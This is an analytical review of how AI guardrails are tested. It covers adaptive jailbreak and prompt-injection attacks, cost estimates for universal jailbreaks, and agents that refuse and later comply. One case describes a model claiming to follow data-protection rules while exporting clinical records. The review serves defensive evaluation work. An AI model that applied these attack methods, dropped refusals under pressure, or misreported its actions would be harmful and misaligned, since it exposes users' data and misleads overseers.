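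Young's recommendation to choose filters mainly by how well they generalize to new prompts would be a mistake if taken literally, because a filter that decided by tossing a coin would be equally accurate on old and new prompts. The two filters with the highest accuracy on the new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, also misjudged about 35% of the harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard misjudged 9%. Keeping some test prompts secret is still worthwhile and takes much less effort than an adaptive attack, but the harmless prompts need to be new as well.

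### Twelve defenses against attackers that adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the group adapted its attacks to each defense, the success rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

Some of the defenses were against jailbreaks, and others were against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The user has done nothing wrong in that case, so the agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task instead of refusing it.

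The defenses worked in different ways, but none was robust. Two add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Static attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. One defense relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the check and 95% when they used it.

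People did even better than programs. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defenses, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The scoring slightly favored the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it.

An adaptive attack can also find weaknesses in the judge. If the attack is rewarded whenever the judge labels a reply harmful, it may learn to elicit useless replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Adaptive attack results scored only by an automated judge deserve more suspicion than static test results scored by the same judge, because a static attack doesn't search for the judge's mistakes.

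The results don't show how hard the defenses are to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defense, and gave the program the filters' confidence scores. They caution against ranking the defenses by these results, because they tested each one using the procedure from its original paper. A defense that a well-funded expert can break may still stop most casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this.

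### Defenses tested since then

A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found far smaller differences between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. It compared the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive attack. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 points. The differences were probably smaller in part because the attackers were weaker, and a weaker attacker misses more of a defense's flaws.

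The most encouraging results come from defenses that don't depend on a language model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of stopping a model from revealing secrets. An attacking program made over 20,000 attempts, revising its approach across hundreds of rounds. It eventually got past all the defenses in which the model had to protect itself. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easy to write when the exact secrets are known in advance. Nobody can list every harmful answer, so the result doesn't carry over to jailbreaks.

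*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical proof covering who may authorize an action, and no adaptive attacker managed to authorize one, even with full inside knowledge. The design doesn't guarantee that hidden instructions never affect the text of a reply, but it stopped 94% of them in a static test and modestly fewer under adaptive attack. Attackers that could see only the reply learned little from it, because it looked like an ordinary answer whether or not the hidden instruction had survived.

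Other defenses control what an agent may do, whatever text it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defenses with an attacker who knows the rules they enforce. The test would also record how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it has to ask for approval. As of June, the paper described it as an open question whether these defenses would hold up against a strong attack.

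A failed adaptive attack doesn't necessarily show that the defense works. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, tested that method with an automated attacker. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's score stayed at zero, so it couldn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The paper rightly doesn't report those runs as evidence of robustness. To show that a defense stopped an attacker, a tester first has to show that the same attacker can succeed against something, such as the same model without the defense.

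Newer models also resist fewer attacks when the attacker has a larger budget. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget.

### Success rates over many attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. For example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

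If every attempt in every scenario had a 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed in about 38% of scenarios within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate is close to that at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others. A Beta distribution fitted to the measured rates at one and ten attempts allows for some of this variation, but it predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is still too high. This suggests that none of the available attacks worked in a sizable share of the scenarios.

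These figures come from a static attack set. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, the security company Gray Swan collected attacks from a contest in which thousands of experts refined them against various models. Gray Swan then selected the ones that worked on several models. The attacks had been heavily adapted before the test, but they didn't change in response to Opus 4.5's replies.

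The same card also gives results for an adaptive attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, in coding tasks. When Opus 4.5 could reason at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time on one attempt and 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts. Without that reasoning, the figures were 0.7% and 17.5%. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, Shade's success rates were 17.7% and 70.0%.

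Opus 4.5 did better against 200 adaptive attempts than against ten attempts from the static set. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that an adaptive test isn't necessarily harder than a static one. Attacks that experts have refined for months can be more effective than those from a program starting on a new problem.

Shade also attacked models that operate a computer through its screen. It never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with reasoning, even in 200 attempts, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With additional safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. We can't tell from these results alone whether the model became more vulnerable or the attacker became stronger, but a perfect score against one adaptive attacker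 can become outdated as quickly as one on a static test.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives, for each model in coding tasks, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The table shows the results for models with reasoning turned on. Probes, an added safeguard, check material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

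| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Shade broke almost a third of the scenarios against Opus 5, even though only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. The smaller improvement matters more to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Small differences in the scenario counts mean little, since Mythos 5 had more broken scenarios with the added safeguard than without it.

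Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact scenario and risks detection with every attempt. But the test could have missed a weakness that first appeared in Opus 5, because Shade learned on these scenarios with earlier models and then applied what it had learned to the new ones.

Anthropic has stopped reporting the Gray Swan benchmark it used for Opus 4.5 because its models scored at or near the best possible result. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they work on many models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic warns against a direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro because that model was a target in the contest that produced the attacks. A static set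 can be unfair to any system that people used to develop its attacks.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Auto mode replaces the user's approval of each action with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

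If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario as one trial raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Those attacks came from a search against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode or the models it was protecting.

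The evaluation also couldn't show much about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With all permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which is less than one success in 720 attempts.

The same announcement reports a more demanding test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks placing artificial attacks in real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples of those that worked. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Improvement on the withheld attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to the examples it was given, although the second test still used attacks from the same project.

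Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack aimed at auto mode with Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls him one of the most credible researchers on prompt injection. Cyber Security News reports that two versions of the attack succeeded in three of five runs and a third in four of five. With so few runs, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 23% to 88% for three successes and 38% to 96% for four. Even the lowest bound, 23%, is far above the limits that the 720 failed attempts seemed to imply.

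Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". The company said that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that a determined attacker can combine steps that each look harmless. Users who need a firm boundary should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. Anthropic had also warned in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk.

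That position is reasonable for a product whose main alternative is a tired user approving commands. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. But a reader who saw only the result of zero in 720 could easily have mistaken it for a guarantee.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of existing attacks worked, while Rehberger measured how reliably one finished attack worked against the system he had designed it for. His success rate therefore doesn't estimate how often attacks on Claude Code succeed in general. It also doesn't measure how much effort the attack took to develop, which matters because a guardrail that takes an expert three weeks to bypass is much stronger than one that takes an afternoon.

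## Does a refusal hold through a long conversation or an automated task?

A test that sends one message and grades one reply suits a chatbot that answers a single question. Many systems now remember earlier messages, search files, send emails and run programs. A system like this can refuse a request at step 5 of a task but carry it out at step 12, and a single-message test would record only the refusal.

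### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant whose user starts with a legitimate request for a summary of an internal sales report. In later messages, the user asks for individual customers' records, says the matter is urgent, claims that a manager has already approved, and asks the assistant to send the data to someone outside the company. Most of these messages would look ordinary in a list of test requests. Even the last would be fine if the approval existed. To judge it, a guardrail has to check the company's policy and current approvals, which are not in the message.

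Some tests now cover long contexts and automated tasks. *AgentBoundary* (2026) gives agents several versions of the same task. One version asks fairly openly for a forbidden action, and another hides the action in a routine-looking workflow with no alarming words. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scatters fragments of a harmful request through up to 64,000 tokens of text, then asks a neutral question that leads the model to combine them. A filter that checked each fragment separately might find nothing that warranted blocking.

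### How rankings change over several turns

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers believe models need outside protection. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 97 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The table shows seven of the models.

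| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models look almost equally safe on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts and the lowest of the 15 models in conversations. For eight models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

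The Nova models' lower success rates in the multi-turn test show that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker with five messages can stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't make the same attacks less successful. Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, which may have made the single-turn test unusually hard for some models. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of conversation. The results also describe base models without the filters that a finished product might have, and Conley and Chang reused existing labels of success without judging the replies again.

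They recommend a manual review of any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points. That difference, like MLCommons' Resilience Gap, can mislead when it is reported without the rates themselves. The rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which did best in conversations, so the multi-turn rate would be a better trigger for review.

### Following the same request through a conversation

Starting every conversation with the same request makes it easier to see the effect of additional turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models this way with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15%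 to 44% of 51st replies.

The simulated user's messages generally became less harmful as the conversation went on, while the replies became more harmful. This suggests that the earlier conversation affects later replies, perhaps because a model that has already made one concession tends to make more. But a message that looks harmless can still refer back to a harmful one. The experiment used only two requests and one automated judge, so it is better evidence that refusals can erode than of how quickly they generally do.

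A long context can change how often a model refuses, even when no user keeps pushing it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful agent tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from about 80%. GPT-5's stayed high. The extra text also made GPT-4.1 nano and Grok much worse at harmless tasks, so GPT-4.1 nano may have refused more because it was confused by the text, not because it had become more cautious.

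### BLINDSPOT and refusals that don't last

BLINDSPOT measures how often an agent refuses and then gives in. Its 35 scenarios cover seven areas of work, including finance, software operations and customer service. Each scenario sets up files or accounts, tools the agent can use, and rules about what it may do. A simulated user follows one of 22 types of attack. In the adaptive ones, it writes each message after seeing the agent's last reply. The tools change the simulated environment, so a file the agent shares at turn 6 is still shared at turn 10. Asif and colleagues produced more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns each.

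Each run gets one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate. A run is indeterminate if a technical fault cut it short. Programs first check what the agent did and whether the rules allowed it. Language models judge what the programs can't settle, and people review the doubtful cases.

The Post-Refusal Failure Rate (PFR) covers only adversarial runs that begin with a refusal of the unsafe request:

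PFR = runs that refuse at first and later complete the unsafe request ÷ runs that refuse at first

The share of all adversarial runs in which the agent refuses and doesn't later give in is then

initial refusal rate × (1 − PFR)

For Claude Opus 4.6, that is 0.76 × 0.92, or about 70%. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, with the last column calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Refused at first | PFR | Refused and held |
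|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 10% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 52% | 15% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 8% |

Opus 4.6's initial refusal rate was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but the difference grows to 28 points when only lasting refusals count. Runs without a lasting refusal weren't all failures, because an agent can stay safe without refusing at first, for example by asking for approval.

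The PFR can't replace the initial refusal rate, because a model that refused in only one run out of 100 and kept refusing throughout that run would have a perfect PFR of zero. Neither number measures whether the refusals were sensible. Mistral Large 3 initially refused in only 20% of adversarial runs, yet it needlessly refused 33% of permitted tasks. Opus 4.6 needlessly refused 17% of permitted tasks, so its tendency to keep refusing may come partly from general caution.

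Failures also became more common as runs got longer. GPT-4o completed the unsafe request in 5% of runs when Asif and colleagues allowed one turn, 11% with four turns, 17% with eight and 22% at full length. When the simulated user couldn't see GPT-4o's replies, the rate was 11% instead of 22%, so about half of the failures depended on the simulated user adapting to those replies rather than just persisting.

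Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some of the figures are inconsistent. They report that Opus 4.6 completed the unsafe request in 4% of adversarial runs, but that 6% of adversarial runs began with a refusal and ended in unsafe completion. The second group should be part of the first, so it can't be larger. The figures for all three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. Llama 3.3 70B is reported to have completed 97% of permitted tasks and needlessly refused 10%, which adds up to more than 100% even though each run has only one label. The figures may come from different sets of runs, or some may be wrong. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence, but errors of this size couldn't account for the difference between a PFR of 8% and one of 60%.

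### What changes when a model can act

Giving a model tools can weaken its refusals from the start. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in two forms, as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were lower with tools for all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

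Telling a model to behave like an agent had little effect on refusal rates by itself. Making the tools available lowered them even when the researchers told the model to answer in ordinary text, and explicitly telling it to use the tools lowered them further. Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect a signal in each model's internal activity that the request was harmful, but that signal had to be stronger to trigger a refusal. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because a language model judged the conversations, while a program checked the tasks for particular tool calls.

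A model can also refuse a request in words while carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces with access to sensitive records. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it queried clinical records and exported a document. Even when told to check that every action was authorized, the models made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final text in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests.

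Some of these models may have looked up the records before declining to reveal them. That is better than revealing them, but a guardrail meant to keep the agent out of the records would still have failed. A judge that reads only the final text would count these runs as successes.

### The same model inside a scientific agent

Developers often build agents by putting an existing model inside a harness, software that gives the model instructions, tools and a procedure for working through a task. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested whether four GPT models behaved as safely inside five scientific harnesses as they did alone. The test used 50 requests for ways to make chemical compounds more harmful.

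Under an adaptive attack from a program called PAIR, GPT-5.5 showed the largest changes. Its recorded refusal rate fell from 80% for the model alone to 6% inside the harness ChemToolAgent and 8% inside CACTUS. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2% to 60% in both.

CACTUS had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, raising its recorded refusal rate from 10% to 40% and lowering its ASR from 56% to 36%. In ChemToolAgent, however, its ASR rose to 76%. Different harnesses can therefore make the same model safer or less safe, and the same harness can have opposite effects on two models.

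GPT-5.5's ASR rose from 2% to 60%, or from one success to 30 out of 50 requests. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.4% to 10% and 46% to 72%, so the small sample can't explain the increase. The decrease for GPT-5.2, from 28 successes to 18, is much less certain. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per request because of its cost, and they identified refusals by keywords.

The 2% figure probably makes GPT-5.5 on its own look safer than it was. PAIR should have been the stronger attack, but it succeeded on only one request, while a simple one-message rewording got a harmful answer to 26% of the requests within three tries. When Lee and colleagues used the simple rewording against the agents, its success rate was 32% in ChemToolAgent and only 16% in CACTUS. The harnesses clearly made GPT-5.5 more vulnerable to PAIR, but not to every attack.

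Some agents gave harmful answers without any attack. When Lee and colleagues sent the requests in their original wording, GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2% of them within three tries. It did so for 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent and for 2% inside another harness, STELLA.

Tools don't seem to be the main cause here, despite what Rodríguez and colleagues found. Turning off the external tools or the memory in STELLA, or the tools in a harness called Biomni, changed PAIR's success rate against GPT-5.5 by no more than four points. The instructions or the repeated calls to the model might matter more, but Lee and colleagues couldn't separate these effects. Until someone can, a developer has to test the assembled agent and retest it after changing the model, the instructions or the tools.

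### Finding the step where a task went wrong

A final score shows that a run failed, but a developer who wants to fix the guardrail also needs to know when it failed and what could have stopped it. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three steps in each unsafe run:

- *s*, the first step at which the risk is visible
- *b*, the step that breaks the rules
- *h*, the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm

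Suppose the office assistant's user asks it at step 5 to send a confidential file to an outsider, and the assistant refuses because there is no approval. At step 8, after the user insists that a manager agreed, the assistant shares the file. The outsider downloads it at step 10. Here *s* is 5 and *b* is 8, and *h* is 9 because the company could still revoke access just before the download.

A final score would record only that the run was unsafe. The step-by-step record shows that the model identified the problem at step 5 but complied at step 8, and that the check on tool calls let the transfer through. That check could have looked up the approval, so fixing it might help more than training the model to refuse more often. If it had blocked the transfer, the model would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have received the file.

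The record also shows whether the system recovered. If the assistant had revoked access at step 9, it would have prevented the harm, but BLINDSPOT would still count the run as an unsafe completion because the forbidden transfer took place. Averages can also hide whether systems recover. If 40% of replies at some point in Salmani and Lewis's conversations are safe, the other 60% of conversations may have failed for good, or most conversations may be switching between safe and unsafe replies. A refusal can also come too late. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had started the task, when it might already have gathered information or used outside services.

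To collect this evidence, testers have to record the agent's actions as well as its text. When Asif and colleagues judged runs by the final reply alone, they missed 22% of the unsafe completions that their full procedure identified. Combining automatic checks of the agent's actions with language-model judges reduced that to 3%. The full procedure may also have made mistakes, so these figures show how much the simpler methods miss compared with it, not how accurate any of the methods is.

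Even with a complete record, it can be hard to find the step where a long run went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which even leading models did this poorly. BLINDSPOT offers a more direct method. Testers can restore the simulated environment to the moment before a decision, change only what the agent does next, and continue from there. If asking for approval at step 8 prevents the transfer, the system could have avoided the harm at that step. For some of these alternatives, BLINDSPOT only estimates the outcome, which is weaker evidence than running them.

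Gu and colleagues used their three markers to train a monitor that checks each action before an agent takes it. The training favors letting the agent continue before *s*, asking for clarification between *s* and *b*, and stopping the agent from *b* onward. Across five tests of agent safety, the monitor's Youden's J was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the best other open guardrail. GPT-5.6 Luna placed the markers in the training data, so the monitor may have learned that model's mistakes about when to step in. The penalty for stopping too early is still useful, because a monitor that halted the office assistant at step 1 would prevent the leak but also block the legitimate summary.

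## How much does it cost to find a way past a guardrail?

Most guardrails fail against an attacker with enough time, money or skill, so it helps to know which attackers have enough. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer security has long described systems by their "work factor", the effort it takes to break them. The paper compares two hypothetical models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other only on the tenth attempt. A tester who allows ten attempts would record a 100% attack success rate for both.

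A refusal rate is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort unless we know how much money or time each attempt takes. OpenAI reported refusal rates of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had the average chance of working, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success against Sol and 11.8 against Astra. The difference is about nine cents per success if each attempt costs one cent, but more than nine days of work if each attempt takes an expert a day.

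OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results for different numbers of attempts by attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra passes at a given number only if all of those attempts fail to get harmful help. This accounts for persistence but not for how much each attempt costs.

### How FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks

The most detailed estimates of what it costs to get past guardrails come from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In June and July 2026, they tested four current models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, through the companies' own services.

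Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from published research and public forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together 500 more.

There were 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

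Running every combination on every goal against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on 8 goals per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different goals and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 goals. Any that worked on at least 75%, or 54 goals, counted as a universal jailbreak.

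The first stage took about 240,000 attempts. It discards most weak combinations and keeps most good ones. A combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and one that works 20% of the time has a 6% chance.

The table counts each jailbreak once if it was universal in at least one domain. The second column comes from a separate test in which Timm and colleagues sent each goal as a plain request ten times.

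| Model | Plain requests answered at least once, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of plain requests would not have shown this difference, because each model gave harmful help with only one goal in 360 when asked plainly, even with ten tries at each goal.

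Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The random combinations and the expert's did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. A developer without an expert red-teamer could therefore still use random search to find where its guardrails are weakest.

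FAR.AI has built a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this test. A model meets the standard only if no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably get practical help from it in the five domains. Other developers already use defenses that stop such attacks, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed. Timm and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of security. A method that worked on 70% of the goals in every domain would not count as universal, although it would be good enough for many attackers.

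### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues model an attacker who goes through the random combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise runs a longer test to confirm that it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor

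The price per attempt is what the model's maker charges for the text that goes in and comes out, averaged over the candidates.

Each candidate gets 8 attempts in the first test, and those that pass get 95 more in the longer test. If *s* is the share of candidates that pass the first test, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate. The full 103 attempts are enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

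The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common good jailbreaks are. Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests from its measured success rate, then divide the number of candidates by the sum of those chances. If the chances for 1,000 candidates add up to 40, the attacker has to try 25 on average.

The duplication factor raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two candidates by the proportion of techniques they have in common. The factor is 1 if the successful candidates share no techniques and increases as they share more.

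As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs five cents and 10% of candidates pass the first test. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, which cost about 88 cents. Trying 25 candidates costs $22, and a duplication factor of 2 raises the total to $44.

The duplication factor is the least convincing part of the formula. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks from the 1,000 at random will find one that works after about 16 tries, whether the 63 are near-copies or all different. The factor makes more sense for an attacker with a different list, which might not include the one idea behind the near-copies, or for a developer who could block all the near-copies with one fix.

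FAR.AI publishes two kinds of dollar figure, which are easy to confuse. The widely quoted $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are what Timm and colleagues spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies totals of about $3,700 and $5,000. The other figures come from the formula, which estimates what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in each domain.

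| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

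The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest domain by average spending per jailbreak, at $24. By the formula, it is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found any jailbreaks, at $206. Near-duplicates may be the reason, because finding many of them lowers the average but the formula discounts them.

In the technical report, $58 is the cost of developing a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every domain. The report doesn't support that broader claim, and no combination reached the 75% threshold against Grok 4.5 in biology.

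### What the $14,200 bound means

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero and give an unlimited price. They used the 3/*n* rule instead. With no successes among 1,000 random combinations, the true share of universal jailbreaks is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least about 330 combinations on average. They estimated that this would cost $14,200.

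This is a bound on the average, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 35 they tried.

The bound also seems too high for the attacker in the formula. It is $14,200 whether the attacker tests each candidate briefly first or runs all 103 attempts on every one, although brief testing cuts the cost for Grok in chemistry from $719 to $102. An attacker who dropped each failed candidate after 8 attempts would make about a thirteenth as many attempts and, by the same arithmetic, spend roughly $1,100.

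FAR.AI's claim that prices varied "over a hundredfold" is therefore weakly supported. For an attacker who runs the full test on everything, universal jailbreaks cost $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, excluding biology. The lower bound of $14,200 is 15 to 20 times the Grok prices and 2 to 7 times the Gemini prices. The true difference could be far larger, since nobody knows how far the real price exceeds the bound. The ranking is better supported because it also follows from the counts of 63, 18 and zero.

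Even if $14,200 is right, a ransomware gang or a government could easily afford it. A price like that would mostly deter people acting alone with little money.

### How reliable are the counts?

Three automated evaluators judged whether each reply complied, whether it was relevant to the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three to count as a successful jailbreak. Timm and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that people considered safe and missed 23.6% of those they considered successful jailbreaks.

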